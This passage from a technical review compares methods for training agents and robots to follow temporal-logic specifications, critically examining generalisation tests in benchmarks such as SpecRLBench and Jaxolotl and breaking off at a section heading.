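These results are weak evidence of how agents handle new combinations. The training tasks already included combinations such as bishop ∧ queen and knight ∧ ¬bishop, and the researchers held none out for testing. The environment's state is only the king's position, so the other pieces stand on the same squares in every episode. An agent could memorise which of the 64 squares satisfy rook ∧ queen without learning what "and" means.

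### Deliveries in the warehouse

The 2026 experiments are harder to pass by memorisation because the objects move between episodes. Jackermeier and colleagues trained each agent ten times in Warehouse, for 200 million steps per run, and tested every trained agent in 512 episodes per task. DeepLTL and StructLTL used the same curriculum. GenZ-LTL could not use its observation reduction because carrying a vase and standing in a region have different kinds of sensor readings. Instead, it received a list of bits describing its subgoal.

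On the five simplest tasks, which involve visiting regions or handling one object, Boolean formulas brought little benefit. DeepLTL succeeded in 88 to 99% of episodes and StructLTL in 80 to 99%. Both scored 95% on the example above, bringing a vase to region B. The other five tasks are more complicated deliveries of a crate, a vase or both, often under extra conditions. On these, StructLTL succeeded in 84 to 97% of episodes and DeepLTL in 52 to 67%. StructLTL also had the highest success rate in Warehouse (96%) in the later benchmark by Jackermeier and colleagues.

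Most of these tasks are new only in how they arrange their parts over time. The curriculum includes single propositions, conjunctions of up to three propositions such as B ∧ vase ∧ crate, and formulas with one negation such as A ∧ ¬vase. One task, which requires bringing a vase and a crate to region B and putting both down there, ends with a new reach formula, B ∧ ¬vase ∧ ¬crate. No reach formula in the curriculum has two negations, but StructLTL completed the task in 97% of episodes. DeepLTL completed it in 58%, but it did only slightly better on similar deliveries whose parts were all familiar, so the new combination may not be the reason for its lower success rate.

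### The test with three propositions at once

In a separate experiment, Jackermeier and colleagues limited conjunctions in training to two propositions and tested the agents on six tasks involving conjunctions of three.

| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
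| 6 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

This is a held-out test, and StructLTL leads by a large margin. Its result on the sixth task is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.93.

DeepLTL's collapse on the last three tasks is consistent with it being unable to reuse what it learned about individual propositions. In Warehouse, A ∧ vase corresponds to two assignments, while A ∧ vase ∧ crate corresponds to one. If the rest of the curriculum stayed the same, DeepLTL never trained on a reach set with a single assignment, so both the combination and the size of its input were new. StructLTL's input was also a new size, longer than in training, but it was made of the same pieces.

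An agent cannot be in two regions at once, so Warehouse allows only three conjunctions of three positive propositions: a vase and a crate in region A, in region B or at the door. The training tasks could include every pair within these conjunctions, such as A ∧ vase, A ∧ crate and vase ∧ crate. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can extend "and" from two propositions to three when it has practised all the pairs. It doesn't show that the agent could carry out A ∧ vase after practising only A ∧ crate and B ∧ vase. That would be closer to the tests of Hill and León, who held out particular words.

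A policy might also satisfy A ∧ vase ∧ crate without using the third proposition, by habitually picking up both objects. An agent told to bring a vase to region A is free to bring a crate too. Picking up the extra object wastes time, which gives the agent a reason not to do it, but the experiment did not measure how often it happens. León and colleagues handled a similar problem by removing part of the instruction and checking how far the score fell. The same check here would be to give the policy A ∧ vase and count how often it arrives with both objects.

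The ablations also do not establish that the encoder is responsible for the generalization. On the ordinary Warehouse tasks, Jackermeier and colleagues tried replacing it with either a recurrent network that read the formula symbol by symbol or a graph network much like the one from 2025. The recurrent network struggled when the curriculum reached more complex formulas, while the graph network learned quickly at first but became unstable. Both variants performed worse than the original encoder, but this comparison used agents whose curriculum already included conjunctions of three. Testing the variants on the held-out conjunctions would show whether the encoder helps the agent combine propositions in new ways or mainly makes training more reliable.

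## Learning from recorded demonstrations: TeLoGraF

StructLTL and its predecessors learn by trial and error, with a reward for satisfying the formula. *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, MIT, 2025) instead trains a network to imitate recorded solutions, using a dataset that pairs 200,000 formulas with trajectories that satisfy them. With a simulated car, the network satisfied 97% of its training formulas but only 45% of held-out formulas from the same sampler, even though only the best of 1,024 attempts at each one counted.

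### Formulas with time bounds and a score

The formulas are in signal temporal logic (STL), which differs from LTL in two ways. Its temporal operators carry time bounds, so F[10,20] A means "reach A at some point between steps 10 and 20". Its propositions are conditions on numbers, such as "the radius of zone A minus the distance to its centre is above zero". A trajectory therefore has a robustness score ρ, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it:

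- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- ρ(F[a,b] φ) is the highest value of ρ(φ) between steps a and b.
- ρ(G[a,b] φ) is the lowest value of ρ(φ) between steps a and b.

Under the formula F[10,20] A ∧ G[0,64] ¬B, a car that gets 0.3 metres inside the edge of A in time and never comes closer than 0.1 metres to B scores 0.1. If it goes 0.2 metres into B, it scores −0.2, however well it reached A. Because the score also ranks failed attempts, a program can improve a trajectory in small steps until it satisfies the formula.

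### From a syntax tree to a whole trajectory

Like LTL2Action, TeLoGraF encodes the formula's syntax tree with a graph network. Each node starts with eight numbers: the type of operator, the start and end of its time window, three coordinates and a size for the object, and a marker for the left side of an "until". The network's only other information about the task is the robot's starting state, so the formula also has to supply the objects' locations. A new object needs no new symbol, because its position and size describe it completely.

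Nodes pass information to their parents through four hidden layers, and the network then pools all the nodes into 256 numbers, so even the deepest nodes can influence the plan. TeLoGraF plans the whole trajectory at the start and needs information about every goal by then, so it cannot rely on progression to bring deeper parts of the formula within range the way LTL2Action does.

The trajectory comes from flow matching, a method for training a network to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data. Each training step works as follows:

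1. The program takes a demonstration X₁ and an equally large array of random noise X₀.
2. It picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two: Xₜ = tX₁ + (1 − t)X₀.
3. The network receives Xₜ, t, the starting state and the encoded formula, and predicts X₁ − X₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration.

To plan, the program starts from fresh noise and takes 100 small steps in the predicted direction to produce a complete sequence of states and controls. Different noise gives different trajectories, so Meng and Fan generate 1,024 for each formula and keep the one with the highest robustness score.

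### How the formulas got their solutions

The formulas follow four templates:

| Template | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-goal | Reach one object in its time window, and sometimes stay there | F[401,425] G[0,13] A |
| Multi-goal | Reach any one of several acceptable sets of objects | (F[203,496] G[0,4] A) ∨ F[73,444] B |
| Sequential | Reach several objects in a fixed order | F[0,178] ((G[0,11] A) ∧ F[0,365] B) |
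| Partially ordered | Reach some objects only after others | (¬A U[0,512] B) ∧ F[100,400] A |

Any of them can also include obstacles to avoid throughout. Each of the five simulated environments has 10,000 formulas per template, with two demonstrations per formula. In Linear, a point moves freely on a plane, and in Dubins, a car steers and accelerates. In PointMaze, a point moves through a maze, and in AntMaze, a four-legged robot does. In Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints reaches for cubes on a table and avoids red balls.

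For Linear, Dubins and the arm, a solver repeatedly adjusted the controls to raise the robustness score. For the mazes, a program wrote a formula with blank time windows, a search algorithm found a route, and a controller followed it. The program filled in the time windows last, choosing ones that the recorded trajectory satisfied.

The dataset therefore contains only formulas for which some solver found a solution, and the maze deadlines suit the pace of the controller that made the recordings. Meng and Fan trained on 80% of the data and held out the rest. The held-out formulas use the same templates and object counts as the training formulas, so this is an in-distribution test.

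### More than half of the held-out formulas failed 1,024 times

The program submits the trajectory with the highest score, so it fails only if all 1,024 trajectories fail. This happened on 55% of the held-out Dubins formulas, for a success rate of 45%. Even a network that satisfied a formula in one of every 1,024 attempts, on average, would pass about 63% of the time. The 45% is therefore not comparable with the success rates of DeepLTL or GenZ-LTL, which get a single attempt.

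Meng and Fan report high satisfaction on single-goal formulas, but relatively low satisfaction on the three more complicated templates in Linear, Dubins and Franka Panda. If the network solved nearly all the single-goal formulas in Dubins, which make up a quarter of the dataset, it solved only about 27% of the others.

A held-out formula comes with new object positions, time windows and a new starting state as well as new logic, and any of these could cause a failure. The mazes had the highest satisfaction rates of any environment, which Meng and Fan attribute to their fixed layout. The deadlines may also have helped, since an agent that moves at the recorded pace will tend to arrive on time. To isolate the effect of the logic, researchers could keep the objects and starting state from a training example and change only how the formula combines the objects.

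*Vision-TL-Action* (2026), a successor to TeLoGraF, keeps its graph of the formula but removes the objects' coordinates and sizes, so the network has to find the objects in images. *GraF-VTA* (2026), another successor, also uses a graph without coordinates and can generate a new plan as the robot moves. It still trains on formulas paired with demonstrations that satisfy them.

### Comparing encoders on the same recordings

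In online reinforcement learning, an agent with a better formula encoder also collects better experience, so it is hard to tell how much the encoder itself contributes. With recorded demonstrations, Meng and Fan could train four encoders on the same trajectories and keep the rest of the method unchanged. A recurrent network and a Transformer process the formula as a string, while the graph network and a tree-shaped recurrent network use its syntax tree.

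All four encoders satisfied close to 100% of the training formulas, so each could tell the formulas apart and generate suitable trajectories. The two tree-based encoders did better on held-out formulas, mainly on the sequential and partially ordered ones. One likely reason is that a tree-based encoder treats A ∨ B and B ∨ A as the same formula, while a network that reads strings has to learn that they are equivalent.

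TeLoGraF's high training scores show that it had learned its training formulas almost perfectly, so its failures on new ones are failures to generalize. They can't be explained by poor learning of the training formulas, as the failures of Kuo's robot arm could.

### Duplicated clauses as an out-of-distribution test

For their out-of-distribution test, Meng and Fan took held-out formulas and randomly duplicated parts of their conjunctions and disjunctions, so A ∧ B might become A ∧ B ∧ B. The meaning stays the same, so an ideal network would do equally well on the altered formula.

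Every encoder's performance fell as the number of duplicates grew, but it fell less for the tree-based encoders. In most cases, they did better on altered formulas than the string-based encoders did on the originals.

This tests whether the network can handle a familiar task written redundantly. It does not test longer sequences, deeper nesting or new combinations of goals. A program could also delete the duplicates before the formula reaches the network, much as LTL2Action simplifies its formulas after every step. Meng and Fan acknowledge that TeLoGraF performs worse on complex formulas and on those far from its training distribution.

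### Faster than the solver it learned from

Meng and Fan compared TeLoGraF with learned and classical baselines. The learned baselines, CTG and LTLDoG, generate trajectories and use the temporal logic only at test time, to steer generation towards satisfying the formula. The classical baselines search for a trajectory from scratch for every formula. One is the gradient-based solver that produced many of the demonstrations. The other, CEM, repeatedly samples trajectories and concentrates on the best ones.

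A version of TeLoGraF that uses a diffusion model instead of flow matching had the highest satisfaction rate in four of the five environments. Diffusion models also turn noise into data, but they learn to remove the noise gradually. In the two mazes, all the learned methods scored about the same, so training on formulas brought little benefit there.

Flow matching was better for speed. Cutting the number of generation steps from 100 to 10 reduced the running time to a tenth with almost no drop in the satisfaction rate. With only two steps, the rate in Dubins fell from 0.97 to 0.94 on training formulas and from 0.45 to 0.34 on held-out ones. On the robot arm, the ten-step version was 124 times faster than the gradient-based solver and 61 times faster than CEM, and satisfied more formulas than either.

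The network beat the solver it had learned from, but the solver had a limited number of iterations in this comparison. The network had trained only on the solver's successes and could choose from 1,024 attempts.

### One fixed formula, many degrees of satisfaction

The earlier paper *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2024) trained a Transformer to predict the next action in recorded trajectories. Despite the paper's title, the Transformer never receives a formula. Its inputs include the robustness score of the path so far and a target score for the rest, both computed from one fixed formula per type of task. In the Run tasks, for example, the robot must always stay between two boundaries and must slow down within five steps if it exceeds a speed limit. The method satisfied the formula in 97% of episodes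 in Run, 86% in Circle and 76% in Reach, although only 20%, 9% and 3% of the recorded trajectories did so. A simpler method that imitated only the successful recordings reached 78%, 49% and 34%. Labelling failures with their scores therefore seems to make them useful for training. TeLoGraF's demonstrations contain only successes. The Transformer can adjust to a different target score, but it must be retrained for a new formula.

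### hint²: formulas only at test time

Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, remove formulas from training altogether. Their method, hint², first trains a diffusion policy on recordings of a robot, without telling it what the robot was trying to do. It also trains a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Here it predicts which propositions will become true after a short series of actions. At test time, an automaton tracks progress through the LTL formula. The policy proposes 32 series of eight actions, and the robot executes the one that the world model expects to bring the automaton closest to acceptance. A second world model predicts the robot's movements in more detail, so that a program can adjust the actions to respect safety constraints. The ideal version of this guidance is

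π̂(a | s, q) ∝ π(a | s) · P(φ | s, q, a),

where π is the original policy, s the state of the environment, q the state of the automaton, and P the probability of satisfying the formula φ after action a. The formula can make an action more or less likely, but it cannot add a behaviour that the policy never learned.

Zoellner and colleagues trained hint² on six hours of human play and tested it in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button. It succeeded 91% of the time when asked for a single behaviour and 99% of the time on nine more complex formulas, including a chain of four actions and an endlessly repeating cycle. The second rate was higher partly because the researchers had removed loose blocks from the table for those tests. They also had a real robot use hint² to pour from a box into two bowls alternately. It succeeded in all five runs, with success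 defined as two full cycles.

These results show that an agent can do well on new formulas if its learned parts never have to interpret them. A comparison with FLOWER, a robot model that follows English commands, supports this. FLOWER could carry out individual behaviours but not longer instructions. When a language model tracked which steps were complete and gave it one command at a time, FLOWER did as well as hint² but needed much more computation. In CALVIN, hint² looks only one change of propositions ahead, so it is nearly myopic. That does little harm on a table where no action makes a later one impossible, but hint² could choose the wrong room in LTL2Action's example with the locked doors. Its set of propositions is also fixed, so adding one would require retraining the world model.

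### The price of a solved example

TeLoGraF can learn from formulas with narrow time windows that an agent exploring at random might never satisfy. But each training formula first needs a demonstration from a solver that works in the environment, so formulas the solver cannot solve are missing from both training and testing.

Learning from recorded demonstrations also limits the variety of formulas, whereas an online sampler can produce a new one for every episode. TeLoGraF trained on about 32,000 formulas per environment and went through the recordings 1,000 times, so it had many chances to memorise them. More formulas might narrow TeLoGraF's gap, as they did for Kuo's Symbol agent. Training TeLoGraF on several dataset sizes would test this.

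*GraSP-STL* (Hou, Liu and Yin, 2026) uses recorded movements that were not aimed at any particular formula, rather than a dataset of solved formulas. From these movements, the method learns how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. It then builds a graph of reachable states and searches it for a route that satisfies the new STL formula. Hou, Liu and Yin argue that networks trained end to end often need substantial expert data and generalize poorly to unseen formulas, which fits TeLoGraF's results. Their planner checks the formula against the planned route, so the robot can still violate the formula if it strays from that route.

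Meng and Fan have also worked on STL without demonstrations. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, with a program that divides the formula into subgoals and proposes a time for each. The agent receives rewards at every stage, which reduces the need for solved examples.

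## Unseen formulas across five methods: SpecRLBench

Papers on these methods mostly use their own test formulas, so the reported success rates are hard to compare. SpecRLBench, which Guo and colleagues released in April 2026, tests five methods on the same formulas in the same environments. In LetterWorld, LTL2Action's success rate fell from 59% on in-distribution formulas to 1% on out-of-distribution ones. The other four methods lost between 4 and 13 percentage points, and we should expect most of that loss because the out-of-distribution formulas require more visits.

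### Nineteen variants and two sets of formulas

The benchmark has 19 variants of three basic environments: LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and Arm. In Arm, a robot arm with seven joints moves its gripper to some coloured regions in the space around it and avoids others, without grasping anything. The variants change the robot, its sensors, how much of the environment it sees, whether the zones move, and the number of robots.

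Guo and colleagues ran LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL, RAD-embeddings, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL using each method's official code. They gave all five the same policy and critic sizes, learning rate and number of training steps (15 million). They trained each method with five random seeds and ran 100 trajectories per seed.

Each basic environment has five in-distribution and five out-of-distribution formulas for finite tasks. This is one of each from LetterWorld:

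- in-distribution: ¬d U ((e ∨ k) ∧ (¬g U (h ∧ F i)))
- out-of-distribution: ¬d U ((e ∨ f) ∧ (¬g U (h ∧ F (i ∧ (¬j U (k ∧ F l))))))

The in-distribution formula requires the agent to reach e or k while avoiding d, then h while avoiding g, and then i. The out-of-distribution formula starts almost the same way, but after i the agent must also reach k while avoiding j, and then l.

Every out-of-distribution formula requires five visits and ends with the same pattern, F (i ∧ (¬j U (k ∧ F l))), with different letters or colours filled in. The in-distribution formulas require two or three visits, 2.6 on average. The comparison is therefore mainly between short and long tasks, and covers only a narrow range of new structures.

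The label "in-distribution" is also imprecise. Guo and colleagues use it for formulas from the training distribution, but GCRL-LTL normally trains on single propositions, DeepLTL on reach-avoid sequences and RAD-embeddings on automata. Neither of LTL2Action's original samplers could produce any of the ten LetterWorld formulas, because one sampler combines "until" with single letters only and the other has no avoid clauses.

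### How much of the drop is due to length?

The next table gives the success rate followed by the violation rate. The last column is my estimate of what the out-of-distribution success rate would be if longer formulas were harder only because they require more visits. It assumes that each visit succeeds independently, with the same probability in short and long formulas. For DeepLTL in LetterWorld, a success rate of 0.83 over 2.6 visits implies 0.83^(5/2.6), or about 0.70, over five visits.

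| Environment and method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Success expected from accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, LTL2Action | 0.59 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.23 | 0.36 |
| LetterWorld, GCRL-LTL | 0.76 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.10 | 0.59 |
| LetterWorld, RAD-embeddings | 0.91 / 0.08 | 0.79 / 0.11 | 0.83 |
| LetterWorld, DeepLTL | 0.83 / 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.03 | 0.70 |
| LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.96 |
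| ZoneEnv, LTL2Action | 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.40 | 0.35 |
| ZoneEnv, GCRL-LTL | 0.85 / 0.09 | 0.63 / 0.11 | 0.73 |
| ZoneEnv, RAD-embeddings | 0.92 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.15 | 0.85 |
| ZoneEnv, DeepLTL | 0.84 / 0.09 | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.72 |
| ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Arm, LTL2Action | 0.37 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Arm, GCRL-LTL | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.82 / 0.17 | 0.82 |
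| Arm, RAD-embeddings | 0.96 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Arm, DeepLTL | 0.98 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Arm, GenZ-LTL | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to unfamiliar automata and longer subgoal sequences, and conclude that agents need more robust representations of formulas. These figures give little support to that explanation for DeepLTL. Its success rate is within one percentage point of the estimate in all three environments, and in successful LetterWorld episodes it needed about as many moves per visit on long formulas (2.9) as on short ones (2.8). GenZ-LTL never has to interpret a long sequence, yet its success rate also fell by about as much as estimated.

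GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings lost more than expected in ZoneEnv, probably because they ran out of time. Their successful attempts at the long formulas took over 700 of the 1,000 available steps on average. Timeouts rose from 6% to 26% of episodes for GCRL-LTL and from 2% to 16% for RAD-embeddings. Both methods took about as many steps per visit on long formulas as on short ones, so the long formulas left them less time to spare.

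RAD-embeddings also did worse than expected in Arm, where timeouts rose from 3% to 23%. It needed about 70% more steps per visit than DeepLTL on the long formulas, so slowness may again be the reason. But its network takes the whole automaton as input, so difficulty with larger automata could also explain the result.

LTL2Action is the only method that fell far below the estimate everywhere. Accumulated errors would have reduced its success rate in LetterWorld to about 36%, but it succeeded in 1% of episodes, violated the formula in 23% and timed out in 76%. GenZ-LTL needed only about 13 of the 75 available moves for the same tasks, so LTL2Action must usually have got stuck or wandered.

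These estimates are rough because success rates for the four stronger methods varied by up to 11 percentage points between runs, so differences of a few points mean little. DeepLTL's close match could also be partly luck, because the visits are not really independent.

Violation rates rose by at most nine percentage points for every method except LTL2Action. One reason is that the long formulas end with an avoid clause that an agent cannot permanently break, so this clause tests speed more than safety.

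### From two visits to ten, and from one letter to several

Guo and colleagues varied length and set size separately in LetterWorld. Their sequences have between two and ten subgoals, either with or without avoid clauses. In sequences without avoid clauses, they enlarged the set of letters that would complete each step:

- one letter per step: F (a ∧ F l)
- two letters per step: F ((a ∨ b) ∧ F (k ∨ l))

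SpecRLBench kept a single target at each step and enlarged the forbidden set in sequences with avoid clauses, as in ¬(a ∨ b) U (c ∧ (¬(d ∨ e) U f)).

On sequences with one letter per step and nothing to avoid, the success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell consistently from length two to length ten. The policies of these three methods receive more of the task than the current subgoal, so unfamiliar inputs may have contributed. DeepLTL's decline, however, contrasts with the 98% success rate that Jackermeier and Abate reported for it on sequences of twelve visits. Their agent was also much better at short tasks than the one in SpecRLBench, which timed out on 14% of the in-distribution LetterWorld formulas even though its successful episodes took only seven moves. An agent that sometimes gets stuck on the way to a single letter has more opportunities to do so in a longer sequence.

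The larger target sets are better evidence of a failure to generalize. Every path that satisfies F (a ∧ F l) also satisfies F ((a ∨ b) ∧ F (k ∨ l)), so an agent could ignore the extra letters and do just as well. But LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to succeed less often as the target sets grew. Accumulated errors or a lack of time can't easily explain this, because the number of required visits stays the same and the nearest target can only get closer. In DeepLTL's original curriculum, a reach set never has more than two letters, so larger sets would be new to the agent.

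When agents succeeded, they often needed fewer moves with larger target sets, but GCRL-LTL's number of moves barely changed. Its planner chooses a route from learned estimates, which Guo and colleagues suggest don't always lead to the best one. They also calculated the shortest possible routes with Dijkstra's algorithm. Some methods came close to these on tasks without avoid clauses, but every method took longer than necessary when there were letters to avoid.

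Success fell for all methods, including GenZ-LTL, as the sets of forbidden letters grew. GenZ-LTL still had the lowest violation rate, while violations rose substantially for the others. Each additional forbidden letter blocks two more squares, so even an agent that understood the formula perfectly might succeed less often. This test therefore cannot separate misreading the formula from difficulty navigating the grid.

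### Violations when the task never ends

The infinite tasks combine a permanent avoid clause with one of three kinds of behaviour. In recurrence tasks, the agent has to keep visiting certain places. In response tasks, each visit to one place creates an obligation to visit another. In persistence tasks, the agent has to reach a zone and stay there. Guo and colleagues tested the three methods that can handle such tasks and report these violation rates:

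| Environment and task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| LetterWorld, recurrence | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| ZoneEnv, response | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| ZoneEnv, recurrence | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| ZoneEnv, persistence | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Arm, response | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arm, recurrence | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Arm, persistence | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

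The LetterWorld recurrence tasks are the most restrictive. The agent must keep visiting five letters and never touch six others, which occupy 12 of the 49 squares. DeepLTL broke these formulas in 37% of episodes, compared with 9% in the same group's 2025 tests, where the agent had to keep visiting three letters and avoid three others. DeepLTL's original curriculum never forbids more than three letters at once, so the larger forbidden set may have contributed to the increase, along with the more crowded grid and the extra visits. GenZ-LTL trains on forbidden sets of every size and broke the formulas in only 3% of episodes.

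Much of the increase over finite tasks comes from longer episodes. In the persistence tasks, GenZ-LTL stayed in its target zone for about 8,000 steps on average, so an episode lasts at least eight times as long as a finite ZoneEnv task.

The response and recurrence tasks in ZoneEnv turn out to be the same tasks written in two ways. One response formula is

GF blue ∧ G (blue ⇒ F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta),

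and the matching recurrence formula is

GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta).

If the agent visits blue infinitely often and every visit to blue is followed by a visit to green, it also visits green infinitely often. Conversely, if it visits green infinitely often, every visit to blue is followed by one to green. The other two pairs are equivalent for the same reason. The benchmark therefore contains fewer distinct infinite tasks than it seems to, but it also accidentally tests whether rewriting a formula changes an agent's behaviour. In ZoneEnv, rewriting changed no method's violation rate by more than two percentage points, as one would hope from methods that first translate formulas into automata.

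### Several robots, partial views and moving zones

For tasks with more than one robot, Guo and colleagues reused policies trained with a single robot. A program finds the shortest path through the automaton for the joint formula and gives each robot its own subgoals. The evaluation does not count collisions. The table gives success rates, then violation rates, for finite tasks with two robots.

| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
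|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot has its own goals | 0.60 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.19 | 0.80 / 0.06 |
| The robots share goals | 0.44 / 0.04 | 0.51 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.01 |
| Both kinds of goals | 0.63 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.05 |

GenZ-LTL succeeded in only 80% of two-robot episodes even when the robots had separate goals. Two independent robots that each succeed 98% of the time should both succeed in about 96% of episodes. Part of the gap may come from choosing the shortest path through the automaton, which is not always the easiest to carry out. Shared goals are harder because both robots may have to be in a blue zone at the same moment, and neither has learned to wait for the other. Nearly all failures on these tasks were timeouts. Guo and colleagues note that tasks where one robot needs to know another's progress would require communication, which none of these methods provides.

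The remaining tests use in-distribution formulas in harder environments. Success fell and violations rose when the LetterWorld agent could see only part of the grid, when cameras replaced lidar, when zones moved, and when a car or a four-legged robot replaced the simple robot. The same happened in a version of Arm where formulas also restrict the arm itself, such as requiring it to stay out of green and yellow until the gripper reaches magenta. These results show that agents depend on favourable conditions even for short formulas, but they don't measure how well agents handle unseen formulas.

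### Why did LTL2Action do so well in 2021?

In 2021, LTL2Action earned an average reward of 0.98 in LetterWorld on avoidance formulas six steps deep, twice the depth it had trained on. SpecRLBench also tested it in LetterWorld but reported a 1% success rate, which seems to contradict the earlier result.

The choice of metric cannot explain the difference. On the reward scale that Vaezipoor and colleagues used, LTL2Action's out-of-distribution result in SpecRLBench is 0.01 − 0.23 = −0.22, which widens the gap.

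The depth of the graph network is also an unlikely cause. If Guo and colleagues kept the official setting of eight rounds, every letter in two of the five out-of-distribution LetterWorld formulas was close enough to the root of the syntax tree to influence the first action, and in the other three only the final letter was too deep. In the 2021 test, more letters were too deep, and the agent still succeeded.

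The six-step formulas from 2021 repeat a single pattern, "avoid this letter until you reach that one", while the SpecRLBench formulas mix "until" with "eventually" and often forbid two letters at once or offer a choice of two. This difference should matter more to a network that processes the syntax tree than to DeepLTL or GenZ-LTL. However, the in-distribution formulas contain the same mixture and LTL2Action satisfied 59% of them, so the mixture alone does not explain a success rate of 1%.

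Stronger evidence that training matters comes from the version of LTL2Action that Jackermeier and Abate trained. It succeeded on only 13% of formulas with the same six-step pattern as the 2021 test, so the difference from the 2021 result must come from the trained agent or the way they ran it. Their agent trained for less time and practised only sequences of three visits without avoid clauses or of two steps with them, while the 2021 agent practised on avoidance formulas as large as the six-step test.

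Another of Jackermeier and Abate's results fits this explanation:

F ((a ∨ c ∨ j) ∧ F b) ∧ F (c ∧ F d) ∧ F k

This formula has almost the same form as the partially ordered tasks from 2021, except that the 2021 sampler never generated a choice of more than two letters. LTL2Action succeeded on every attempt at those earlier tasks. SpecRLBench's version of the agent, trained on single sequences, succeeded on 41% of attempts at this formula.

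Training on more complex formulas does not reliably solve this problem, though, since Jackermeier and Abate found that it made LTL2Action worse. Vaezipoor and colleagues may have succeeded with complex formulas because every formula in a family followed the same pattern, or because they trained for longer. Neither group tested these explanations separately.

The agent in SpecRLBench also performed poorly on in-distribution formulas. Its average reward on them was 0.59 − 0.13 = 0.46, compared with 0.98 for the 2021 agent on its own training tasks. Some of its failures on long formulas therefore probably occurred because it hadn't learned the basic task. But if its errors had only accumulated from one visit to the next, it would still have satisfied about a third of the long formulas, so something about those formulas made each visit harder.

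The most likely explanation is that LTL2Action can handle deeper formulas when it has thoroughly learned a single repeating pattern, but not when the formulas mix structures or the agent has been trained less well. Researchers could test this by training the agent once with the 2021 sampler and once with SpecRLBench's training tasks, for the same number of steps, and testing both versions on both sets of test formulas.

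### How fair is the comparison?

Five formulas per set is few, especially since the five long ones share the same ending. Their letters mostly run in alphabetical order, which suggests the researchers wrote the formulas by hand instead of sampling them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that current methods could fail on more diverse formulas and that coloured zones are a poor substitute for real applications.

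Jackermeier and colleagues object that running each method from its original code leaves differences in training and evaluation unrelated to the methods themselves. The settings that Guo and colleagues did standardize may also not suit every method equally well. For example, GCRL-LTL originally used networks with hidden layers of 512, 1,024 and 256 units in ZoneEnv, and SpecRLBench reduced its policy to three layers of 64. The reduction may not have mattered much, since GCRL-LTL's 85% success rate on short ZoneEnv formulas in SpecRLBench is close to what Jackermeier and Abate found with the larger networks.

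The four researchers who built the benchmark also developed GenZ-LTL, the method with the highest success rate in every environment. They know best how to tune it, and the benchmark's design suits it because each observation has separate parts for the coloured zones and the robot. GenZ-LTL's observation reduction depends on this separation, while the other methods can use the two parts together.

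## Six methods in one codebase: Jaxolotl

Jackermeier and colleagues reimplemented six methods with shared parts to avoid the code differences that complicate SpecRLBench's comparison, and trained each method ten times. They released the result, Jaxolotl, in September 2026. GenZ-LTL succeeded on 99 to 100% of finite tasks wherever its observation reduction applies. Without the reduction, it reached only 45% on a robot arm, where StructLTL reached 94%.

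### What the methods share

The six methods are LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL, StructLTL and the newer SemLTL. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) introduces SemLTL, which labels each automaton state with the formula that remains to be satisfied and gives the policy a list of numbers computed from that label. The program can compute each label without the rest of the automaton, so it can build the automaton one state at a time as the agent moves.

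In Jaxolotl, all six methods use the same basic training algorithm and the same kinds of network for processing observations and choosing actions. They differ mainly in how they represent the task. The other two differences are that GenZ-LTL adds its safety constraint and GCRL-LTL needs versions of the continuous environments with a fixed list of actions.

The agents train in LetterWorld, ZoneEnv, Warehouse and a version of SpecRLBench's Arm, in which a gripper has to reach or avoid eight coloured spheres. Each environment has ten finite test formulas and ten that require repeating something forever. ZoneEnv and Warehouse have ten more that require the agent to reach a state and stay in it.

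Ten runs per method are practical because the code turns automata and syntax trees into fixed-size tables before training, so the whole training loop can run on a graphics card. Training ten GenZ-LTL agents in ZoneEnv took 3.7 minutes on a desktop computer, compared with 13.4 hours for the original code.

To check their versions, Jackermeier and colleagues reran the original code of four methods in ZoneEnv. For the other two, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, they used the success rates that Jackermeier and Abate had reported. All six versions came within 1.1 percentage points of these results. Jaxolotl therefore reproduces the weak LTL2Action agent from the DeepLTL experiments, but doesn't explain why the 2021 agent did so much better.

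### Why each trained policy counts once

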